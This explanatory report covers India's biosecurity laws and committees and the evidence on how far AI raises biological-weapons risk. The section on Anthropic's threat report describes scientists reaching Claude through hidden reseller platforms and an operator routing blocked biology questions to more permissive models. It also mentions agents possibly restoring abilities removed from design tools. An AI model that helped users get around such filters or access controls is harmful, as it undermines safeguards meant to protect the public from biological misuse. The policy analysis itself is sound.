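# India's biosecurity rules and AI-enabled biological threats

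## What is biosecurity, and who is responsible for it in India?

Biosecurity means practices that prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, such as bacteria, viruses and toxins, and that detect and contain a release if prevention fails. In India, about a dozen central authorities and the state governments are responsible for it, under separate laws on the environment, epidemics, weapons, trade and data. Most of these laws predate AI systems that can design proteins or guide a student through a laboratory method. Biologists now use such systems routinely, but the systems could also help someone deliberately cause an outbreak.

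### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety is the set of practices that prevent accidental infection or release of biological agents. Microbiologists often work at a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps contaminated air away from them. If the cabinet leaks and a technician breathes in the microbe she is growing, biosafety has failed. If a colleague steals a sample from the freezer, biosecurity has failed. *Biological Risks in India* (Sharma, 2020), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, describes biosafety as protecting humans from pathogens and biosecurity as protecting pathogens from humans. Its Indian example of a biosafety failure is a researcher who caught buffalopox virus in a laboratory in 2014.

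Locks, stock lists, staff training and incident reports serve both biosafety and biosecurity, so it makes sense to manage the two together. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats them as a continuum, with some measures belonging to only one end. Protective clothing and airflow are biosafety. Checks on whether staff are reliable, and on who can open the laboratory's computer files, are biosecurity, so a laboratory without them can pass every safety inspection and still be easy to steal from.

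WHO's definition of biosecurity also covers technology, information, equipment, skills and data. On that reading, copying a drive of sensitive genetic data is a security incident even if no biological material is taken. This matters for AI because AI tools learn from data and produce designs, neither of which is an organism.

Farm and environment officials use "biosecurity" in another sense, to mean keeping out foreign pests and invasive species, and WHO warns laboratories not to confuse the two. According to Sharma, Indian regulation covers both, from the theft of a research strain to the arrival of an infested shipment at a port. A deliberate attack on crops or cattle would fall under both senses.

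Detection belongs in the definition of biosecurity because natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks can look the same to the doctors treating the first patients. The *Hindustan Times* article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts an outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax killed dozens of people in 1979. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line running downwind from a military plant.

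### Dual-use research, AI tools and uplift

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" and gives laboratories a list of warning signs, such as work that would make an agent spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts, or evade vaccines, treatments or diagnostic tests. A vaccine team may have excellent reasons to study how a virus escapes immunity, but an attacker could misuse the findings whatever the team's motives. WHO was still introducing the idea to Indian laboratories in December 2024, when, according to WHO India's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025), it held an online briefing for 66 laboratory scientists and experts, including people from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR).

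*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI system that could contribute to biological threats. Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions, explain methods and plan tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to increase the number of people who could attempt something harmful, and their combination with design tools to increase the worst harm anyone could cause. IndiaBioscience, an organisation for Indian life scientists, draws much the same distinction in its commentary on India, saying that language models lower the barriers while design tools add to what trained people can do.

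Some biological design tools are called "protein language models" or "genomic language models" because they learn patterns in biological sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in words. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how scientists used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. The paper also points out that developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions, but that this makes little sense for a model that takes in one sequence and puts out another, because it has no representation of what the user intends. This matters for regulation because control has to come from outside the model. The distinction between chatbots and biological design tools is also becoming less clear, as developers now build agents, which are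 language models that can run design software and sometimes laboratory robots on a user's behalf.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, compared with the other resources available. Suppose students with textbooks and the internet complete 30 per cent of a set of tasks, and similar students who also have an AI system complete 35 per cent. The uplift is five percentage points, however impressive the AI system's answers look on their own. Uplift also depends on the user. A novice might gain a basic explanation, while an expert might mostly gain speed. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user. A well-funded state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, though even a small gain could matter a great deal.

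### From an idea to an attack

A biological attack would require someone to form the intent, acquire the knowledge, choose or design an agent, obtain materials, produce a usable quantity and release it. Different people can intervene at each stage.

Intent is mostly a matter for police and intelligence services. Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad said that in November 2025 it had foiled an Islamic State-linked plot to extract ricin, a natural toxin, for attacks in several cities, as Nanjappa (2026) reports in *India faces fresh terror threat as ISIS steps up bio-weapons propaganda*. The article relies partly on unnamed officials for its wider claims. AI companies may also notice intent when a user's questions form a worrying pattern, and laboratories may notice it when they vet the people they hire. Vetting matters because an insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain.

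Language models are most obviously relevant as a source of knowledge. They can gather scattered information, explain it at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions. Their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests, limit who may use the most capable versions and watch for misuse. Scientists, funders and journals also have some influence over what knowledge is available, because they help decide what to publish.

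At the design stage, the relevant AI systems are biological design tools, and the developers who build them and decide whether to release them openly have the most control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), anyone can run a private copy, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. But an attacker may not need to design anything, and controls on design tools would not prevent that kind of attack. Sharma notes that disease-causing pathogens are abundant in nature, and the Gujarat plot, if the police account is right, needed no new molecule.

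Suppliers matter most when the attacker needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, which is called synthesis screening. Making the DNA is often the first step that turns a digital design into a physical object. Laboratories and culture collections can guard the organisms they hold, and customs officers can inspect what crosses the border. Synthesis screening would miss someone who takes a sample from a sick animal or a poorly guarded freezer, because they never order DNA.

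Production requires equipment and practical skill. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies committee report, concludes that AI-enabled biological tools help most with ideas and design, and do not necessarily remove the bottlenecks in making and testing physical products, though better automated laboratories might. Laboratories can make misuse harder at the production stage by controlling access to equipment and reviewing risky projects before work begins.

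After a release, public health services take over. Doctors and veterinarians notice unusual cases, laboratories identify the agent, and health officers trace contacts, isolate patients and distribute treatment. AI can help by picking out odd patterns in disease reports or speeding up vaccine design. Sharma argues that most of what a country needs to handle a natural outbreak would also be vital in an attack, and that it should therefore build those capabilities first. I think this argument is strongest for contagious disease. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so the response would depend more on quick diagnosis and on police finding the source.

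An attacker has to complete every necessary stage, so help with one stage can raise the overall chance of success only as far as the other stages allow. Suppose someone has a one-in-two chance of mastering the knowledge and a one-in-a-hundred chance of managing production (again, invented figures). A perfect tutor for the first stage would at most double the overall chance, and leave it no higher than one in a hundred. The chance would rise further if the tutor also helped with the laboratory work. Much of the disagreement about biological risk is over how much AI helps with that work, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall risk.

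### The Indian authorities

No Indian ministry has charge of all these stages. The principal authorities, with one main duty each, are as follows.

| Authority | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Department of Biotechnology (DBT) | Funds biotechnology and oversees the biosafety of research |
| Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change | Controls the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment |
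| Ministry of Health and Family Welfare | Leads the response to natural disease outbreaks |
| Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), under the health ministry | Runs medical research and sets up diagnostic laboratories |
| National Centre for Disease Control (NCDC), under the health ministry | Runs the national disease surveillance programme |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Leads the response to bioterrorism |
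| National Disaster Management Authority (NDMA) | Issues guidelines on biological disasters |
| Department of Animal Husbandry and Dairying | Tracks disease in livestock |
| Plant quarantine service, under the agriculture ministry | Inspects imported plants and plant material for pests and disease |
| Ministry of External Affairs | Represents India under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons |
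| Ministry of Commerce and Industry | Licenses exports on the SCOMET list of dual-use goods, software and technology |
| Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Administers the laws on information technology and personal data, and leads on AI policy |

These duties overlap. DBT and the environment ministry share the Rules 1989, which cover hazardous and genetically engineered organisms, but work through separate approval committees. Many of the scientists who must follow these rules work in laboratories supported by ICMR, which answers to the health ministry, or by its agricultural counterpart, which answers to the agriculture ministry. Sharma found that dividing responsibility among these organisations makes it hard to apply the biosafety guidelines evenly across the country.

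In an emergency, the cause of the outbreak decides who leads. Under guidelines that NDMA issued in 2008, which are not legally binding, the health ministry handles natural outbreaks, the home ministry bioterrorism, the defence ministry biological warfare, and the agriculture ministry attacks on farming. The National Security Council Secretariat, which advises on national security, has a part in investigating threats, while civilian ministries often coordinate the response. The National Disaster Response Force, a specialist rescue force, has battalions with training for biological emergencies, according to Asianet Newsable's *India strengthens bio-emergency response with IDSP, NDMA guidelines* (2026). (The same article presents the health ministry's surveillance programme as a new launch, but Sharma had already described it in operation in 2020.)

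### The Union and the states

India's Constitution uses three lists of subjects, set out in its Seventh Schedule, to divide lawmaking power between the Union (national) Parliament and the state legislatures. The State List includes public health, sanitation, hospitals, police, agriculture and the prevention of animal disease. The Union List includes defence, treaties, foreign trade, and quarantine at ports and between states. Parliament and the states may both legislate on the Concurrent List, which includes preventing infectious diseases and pests from spreading from one state to another. If a state law conflicts with a Union law on a concurrent subject, the Union law normally prevails.

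Suppose a laboratory worker in Kerala falls ill with the organism she studies. A committee in Delhi may have approved her laboratory's work on it, but the government hospital that admits her, the district health officers who trace her contacts and the police who ask whether a sample is missing all work for the state government. If the disease looks likely to spread to Tamil Nadu, Parliament can also legislate on it.

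The Union can sometimes act on state subjects. Article 253 of the Constitution lets Parliament legislate on any subject, including those on the State List, to carry out a treaty or a decision of an international conference. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, under which the Rules 1989 were made, cites a 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm as its basis. Article 252 lets Parliament pass a law on a state subject for two or more states that ask for one, and other states may then adopt it. In 2020, the Union government used the Disaster Management Act of 2005 to impose a nationwide COVID-19 lockdown, even though health remained a state subject.

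Many states have their own public health laws, which Sharma attributes to the lack of a nationwide policy. In 2017, Tamil Nadu's health department invoked the state's Public Health Act of 1939 to try to make measles-rubella vaccination compulsory for children under 15 without parental consent. Officials in a state with no such Act would need another source of legal authority, so the powers available at the start of an outbreak depend partly on where it begins.

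No single Indian law or body covers biosecurity as a whole. Sharma wrote in 2020 that India had no specific biosecurity policy or legislation, only many regulations for threats from different sources. Namdeo, who presented findings from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, said India still had no biosecurity policy at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026). A member of Parliament quoted in The Indian Express' *One Health Mission work is in progress* said the home ministry has been working on a draft National Biosecurity Policy.

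## How much does AI add to biological risk?

India's need for new rules on AI in biology depends on how much AI adds to existing biological risk. In the largest public laboratory trial of this question, language models from mid-2025 gave beginners at most a modest benefit. Developers say their newer models can help considerably more, especially people with scientific training, but most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. Scientists have also used biological design tools to make viruses that infect bacteria, though they had to build and test hundreds of candidates to get a handful that worked.

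### A laboratory trial with novices

Language models score well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before being assigned to groups, all participants received four hours of training on how to use language models. The only other training was in safety.

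The participants attempted five tasks, none of which involved a dangerous pathogen. Three of the tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the researchers chose in advance, as their main measure, the number of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce.

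So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The main result is therefore only weak evidence that language models make no difference.

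On the other measures, people with language models seemed to do somewhat better. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without. People with language models also tended to get further into the tasks they didn't finish.

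Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under their statistical model, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). Language models might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

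One likely reason the models helped so little, despite doing so well on tests, is that novices could not tell good advice from bad. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved assembling DNA, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Another likely reason is that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

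The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. They also used models without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so they could get fuller answers than an ordinary customer. But the biggest limitation is the age of the models. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants used systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

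### What developers say about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic each set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company needs stronger protections. Both distinguish between helping people with basic training make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one.

Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1, for "chemical and biological". According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed this threshold. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos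 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections for both.

A model rated below CB-2 may still give experts significant help, because Anthropic has changed what CB-2 means. The threshold used to be whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that halved the time an expert team needed might count as significant help without replacing any of the experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to such attackers, but says they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

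OpenAI uses the capability levels High and Critical. In July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Some of its newer tests examine how models could help researchers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and another of how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone.

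These judgements are hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusion that this model also falls short of CB-2. It notes that the evidence on new weapons depends heavily on tests that need a lot of expert time. The gentic.news article argues that gaps in measurement create a bias towards "not crossed". If a company declares a threshold crossed only when it has positive evidence, poor tests tend to produce reassuring answers. The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty leads to more caution.

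Anthropic's claim about CB-1 is compatible with the Boston trial's results. No participant used Mythos, and Anthropic assessed what a model can explain, while the trial counted how many beginners succeeded at laboratory tasks. The trial would need repeating with current models to show whether better explanations now lead to better laboratory work.

### What scientists have used Claude for

Developers can also see what their users ask for. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

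Two of the cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. Its investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest ones for it. The company judged the help to be mainly clerical.

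The filters did much less in the remaining three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely with medical aims, and the filters mostly let them continue. Anthropic says it intended this, because the filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. It now argues that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad in advanced biology, and that companies should offer the most capable tools only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

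These cases are good evidence that trained scientists wanted Claude's help enough to get around the company's controls. They are much weaker evidence that Claude increased what those scientists could do, since nobody knows what they would have achieved without it. In *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay by Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, the virologist Marc Eloit says that he has seen no case in the report in which scientists needed AI to do the work, though he adds that AI puts such work within reach of more people. The essay also cites Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, who says that nobody can tell from the report whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme.

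Wain-Hobson finds it telling that the users hid who they were, but this is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it seems, because scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to hide their location to use Claude for anything. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It chose the five published cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such work is.

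### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

A biological design tool produces sequences, so the main question is whether those sequences work when someone builds them. In the best-known test, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) set out to use the genomic language models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They published the work in *Science* in August as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

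The researchers used as their template a phage that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for decades. They trained the models further on its relatives, generated thousands of genomes and used software to pick the most promising. They then built nearly 300 and tested them on harmless bacteria, and 16, or about 5 per cent, worked.

One of the working phages was different enough from known phages that some classification guidelines would treat it as a new species. The team also tested the phages on two bacterial strains that had become resistant to the original phage. A mixture that included the designed phages overcame the resistance in both, while a mixture of natural relatives failed. This could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It also means that a design tool can sometimes produce useful variety that a comparable set of natural viruses lacks.

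King and colleagues did not show that anyone can use AI to design a virus that infects people, animals or crops. They worked with one of the simplest genomes available and had extensive research to guide them. Evo 2's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the paper reports that this stopped the original model from designing them. It is not clear how long such exclusions will remain effective. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that general AI agents may become able to help users restore abilities that developers have removed from biological tools.

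Other biologists disagree about how worrying the result is. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, a collection of expert reactions, Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University argues that the risk is lower than with ordinary language models, because most designs fail and scientists have to test them one by one. He also doubts that success rates will rise sharply, because genetic training data is limited. Víctor de Lorenzo is more concerned about what would happen if researchers extended the method to viruses that infect more complex cells. Both points seem right. The experiment posed little danger, but it removed a reason to think whole-genome design was out of reach.

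DNA suppliers still have a chance to catch a dangerous design when someone orders it, although AI-designed sequences may be harder for their software to recognise.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

A 5 per cent success rate is a serious obstacle when people have to test every design by hand, but it would matter less if machines could do the testing cheaply. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how far such automation has progressed. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments. GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch.

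The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein without growing living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. According to the Hindustan Times, the reaction components for a gram of protein ended up costing $422, about 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 27 per cent increase in yield.

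This is an impressive result on a narrow problem. The companies used one harmless test protein and one production system, and OpenAI says the method still needs to be tested on others. The robots could measure success easily, which is not true of much biological research. Experienced staff still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures. The work also took place in Ginkgo's existing laboratory, so it did not involve setting one up.

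The experiment therefore does not show that an AI system can run a biology project alone, let alone a weapons project. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous agent. But the result weakens the assumption that laboratory work will always have to be done by people. If more of that work moves to automated laboratories, their owners will have to decide which customers to serve and which experiments to refuse, much as DNA suppliers do now.

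### The dispute over uplift

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons argue that most of the relevant information was already public, so a chatbot that repeats it adds little. Their other main argument is that information was never the hardest part, because an attacker still has to carry out the practical stages. The Boston trial supports this second argument, at least for beginners. Participants had a free laboratory and all the materials they needed, but about 95 per cent of those given unfiltered language models still failed to complete the three main tasks.

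The usual reply to the first argument is that public information still takes work to find and understand. A good tutor can save someone months even if every fact is in a library. This is hard to deny, since legitimate scientists pay for these models for the same reason. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, Anthropic goes further and says that its Claude Fable 5 beats experts on some biology tasks and could give a would-be weapon maker abilities they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, the point about public information applies much less to current models than to those of 2025.

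The reply to the second argument is that the trial used old models and also tested the wrong people. Trained people can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and they already have some of the practical skills the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other studies have found AI helpful to professional researchers. A sceptic could answer that experts need the help least, because they could already do much of the work, and that very few of them want to hurt anyone.

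So the disagreement is largely about people between novices and experts, who have a science degree and some laboratory experience but lack the specialised knowledge that a dangerous project would require. They far outnumber experts, and a language model may supply much of the knowledge they lack. The trial provides little evidence about them because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A similar trial with science graduates and current models would do more to settle the dispute than another written test.

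The evidence so far suggests that AI added a little to what novices could do in 2025 and probably adds more to what trained people can do today. The second claim is much less certain, because it depends mostly on companies' own tests and on cases with no comparison group. Governments do not need to settle the matter before acting on the practical stages, because locked freezers and checks on DNA orders are useful whether or not the person seeking dangerous material had help from AI.

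### What is different about India?

India differs from Boston in who can use these models, how many people have relevant training, and how much damage an outbreak could do.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer their services in India, so people there can easily use the main American models without a hidden reseller. Anthropic's cases were marked by the evasion of regional blocks, but a user in India would have no such blocks to evade, so the company would have to detect misuse from the content of the conversations and what it knows about the account. The availability of these models also means that managers in California make most of the decisions about what the models will refuse to tell people in India.

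Indian universities produce a great many people with undergraduate science degrees, a group that Anthropic's definition of CB-1 mentions. Nearly all of these graduates will do useful work, much of it in an industry that the government valued at $195.3 billion in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. India's large trained workforce means that more people could misuse a capable model, but also that the country loses more when a filter blocks legitimate work. The identity and institutional checks that Anthropic favours could be hardest on scientists at small colleges and new companies, who may struggle to prove that they are legitimate.

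India's dense cities and farms affect how much damage an attack would do more than how likely one is. A contagious disease can spread quickly among people or livestock living close together. According to the Hindustan Times article, a serious outbreak in crops or animals could ruin farmers and stop exports long before investigators knew the cause. A small increase in the chance of an attack would therefore matter more in India than in a country where an outbreak would do less damage.

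None of the evidence above measures uplift among people in India, and the results from Boston may not carry over. People who studied in Tamil or Hindi may have fewer good textbooks and videos, so a model that explains things well in their language could help them more than it helped the American students. But a lack of equipment at their college would limit what anyone could do with the advice. An Indian trial could measure both effects by recruiting novices and science graduates and letting them work in their own languages, in the kind of laboratory they would normally have. It would need an Indian institution able to run the tests and developers willing to provide current models without their usual filters.

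## Who approves and inspects biological research in India?

An organisation's own biosafety committee approves most laboratory biology in India, and a national committee in the Department of Biotechnology (DBT) must also approve the riskier experiments. Both work under the Rules 1989, which give officials wide powers over organisms and the people who handle them. However, nobody has to review a design that exists only on a computer. The committees mainly assess the risk of accidents, and their guidelines give them very little help in judging whether somebody could misuse the results.

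### What the Rules 1989 cover

The environment ministry issued the Rules 1989 in December 1989 and brought them into force in October 1993. The original text, the Ministry of Environment & Forests' *The Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro-Organisms* (1989), covers hazardous microorganisms, genetically engineered organisms and cells, and products that contain any of these. Anyone who makes, imports, exports, stores, uses or sells them in India must comply, whether they work for a university or a company.

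The rules define "microorganisms" broadly, to include the bacteria, viruses and fungi on an official schedule and any not yet discovered. They also cover organisms made with new gene technologies. An Indian laboratory that built the AI-designed phages described earlier would probably have to follow the rules, even though nobody had such viruses in mind in 1989.

Some biological threats fall outside these definitions. Ricin, the toxin in the alleged Gujarat plot, comes from an ordinary plant, so extracting it involves neither a hazardous microorganism nor genetic engineering. India has to rely on its weapons and criminal laws in such cases.

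On paper, the approval rules are strict. Nobody may import, transport, use or sell a hazardous microorganism without permission from the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), which sits in the environment ministry. Researchers may work with pathogens or engineered organisms only in laboratories that the ministry has designated. The rules forbid releasing these organisms into the environment unless GEAC approves a deliberate release as a special case. An approval lasts up to four years and can be renewed for two years at a time. GEAC can revoke it if new evidence of harm emerges or the holder breaks the conditions of the approval. However, the ministry can exempt an organisation from most of these requirements for a particular organism.

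### The six committees

The Rules 1989 divide the work among six committees.

| Committee | Where it sits | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | DBT | Follows developments in biotechnology and recommends safety rules |
| Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBSC) | Each organisation that does the work | Approves lower-risk research, forwards riskier applications and inspects its own laboratories |
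| Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation (RCGM) | DBT | Reviews higher-risk research, writes guidelines and certifies high-containment laboratories |
| Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC) | Environment ministry | Decides on large-scale use and on release into the environment |
| State Biotechnology Coordination Committee | State government, under the chief secretary | Inspects, investigates and acts against violations |
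| District Level Committee | District, under the Collector (its senior official) | Visits sites and plans for emergencies outside them |

Most researchers deal with their IBSC, and with RCGM only if the work is risky. The Rules themselves give IBSCs little to do beyond helping with emergency plans and overseeing certain teaching experiments. The IBSCs' power to approve research comes mostly from guidelines that RCGM wrote later, using its authority to set procedures. DBT can therefore move decisions from one committee to another without amending the Rules, and often does so through an office memorandum, a kind of government circular.

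### Which experiments need approval?

RCGM set out the details in the Department of Biotechnology's *Regulations and Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research and Biocontainment* (2017), which the department describes as binding on every public and private organisation doing this work. The guidelines sort microorganisms into four risk groups. Risk Group 1 organisms are unlikely to cause disease in people, animals or plants. Risk Group 2 organisms can cause disease, but the risk of it spreading is limited. Risk Group 3 organisms usually cause serious or lethal disease but do not ordinarily pass from one individual to another. Risk Group 4 organisms cause serious disease and spread readily. If an organism isn't on the lists, the researcher must assess it and cannot assume it belongs in Risk Group 1.

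The risk group largely determines the biosafety level (BSL) of the laboratory. A BSL-1 laboratory needs little more than washable surfaces, a sink and safe working habits. BSL-2 adds safety cabinets and an autoclave, which sterilises waste with steam. In a BSL-3 laboratory, fans keep the air pressure lower than in the surrounding rooms so that air flows inwards, filters clean the exhaust air, and nobody works alone. BSL-4 laboratories are isolated buildings or zones where staff work in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets.

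These groups rank organisms by their danger to laboratory staff and the people around them, not by their usefulness to an attacker. The criteria are how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether treatment exists and whether it could cause an epidemic. Both the 1989 schedule and the 2017 list put the bacterium that causes anthrax, the disease in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, in Risk Group 2. The Department of Biotechnology (DBT) replaced the list in 2021, according to its online index, *Rules, Acts & Guidelines*. A new list can move an organism to a different group, but a system built on these criteria will still tend to underrate agents that are easy to treat in a laboratory worker and would do great harm in an attack.

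Genetic engineering can make an organism more dangerous, so engineering experiments have categories of their own. The Department of Biotechnology's *Handbook for Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBSCs)* (2020) explains which approval each one needs:

- Category I covers work such as putting a well-understood, harmless gene into a harmless microbe. The researcher has to inform the IBSC before starting, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.
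- Category II includes infecting animals with engineered Risk Group 2 microbes. The IBSC must authorise it in advance.
- Category III and above includes adding genes to Risk Group 3 organisms, or adding toxin genes to organisms that already cause disease. The IBSC must authorise it, and RCGM must then approve it.

Research on Risk Group 3 or 4 organisms needs both approvals even if it involves no genetic engineering. Some experiments, such as those that involve very potent toxins or aim to control wild populations, fit none of the categories. The IBSC, RCGM or both judge these case by case.

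The lead researcher initially decides which category applies, so a mistaken or dishonest classification could put a risky experiment through the easier approval process. The IBSC can correct the classification, but under Category I it might not review the project until after the work has begun.

DBT has moved more decisions to IBSCs. In 2015 it let them approve imports and exchanges of lower-risk material, and in 2020 it streamlined the procedures for developing biological drugs. Since September 2025, drug developers have been able to rely on IBSC approval for lower-risk work.

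### Who inspects the laboratories?

RCGM certifies BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Under the Department of Biotechnology's 2017 guidelines, existing laboratories had to obtain a certificate, and new ones need one when they begin operating. RCGM sends an expert, who goes through a checklist with the person in charge. The certificate lasts three years, and RCGM renews it after an audit.

The 2017 checklist for BSL-3 laboratories covers engineering and hygiene thoroughly, including whether the air pressure is right, whether a qualified person has tested the filters and whether staff know how to clean up a spill. One of its 27 questions about how the laboratory operates concerns restricting access. None concerns vetting staff or protecting computer files, both of which WHO treats as part of laboratory biosecurity. DBT issued newer BSL-3 guidelines in 2020 and 2024, so inspectors may now ask more.

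Most biology takes place in BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories, which don't need this certificate. The IBSC inspects these itself. State and district committees can also enter any premises at any time if they show identification. They can take samples and demand whatever information they need, including accounts. If there is an immediate danger, they can act without notice and charge the cost to whoever is responsible.

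These are strong powers, but the Ministry of Environment & Forests' text requires state and district committees only "wherever necessary" and sets no minimum number of visits. A district committee includes the Collector, a factory inspector, the chief medical officer, an agriculture officer and a district microbiologist or pathologist, who is its designated technical expert. It could check the locks, drains and emergency plan, but would probably struggle to judge whether an AI-designed protein was dangerous.

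### Penalties

Anyone who breaks the Rules 1989 also breaches the Environment (Protection) Act, 1986. The punishment used to be up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees), or both. Since April 2024, under the Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023, an official can instead impose a penalty of up to ₹15 lakh (1.5 million rupees), and more if the breach continues. Prison is now mainly for people who fail to pay within 90 days. The 2017 application form for laboratory certification carries a warning that a false statement may lead to imprisonment under the Act, but that threat is now much weaker.

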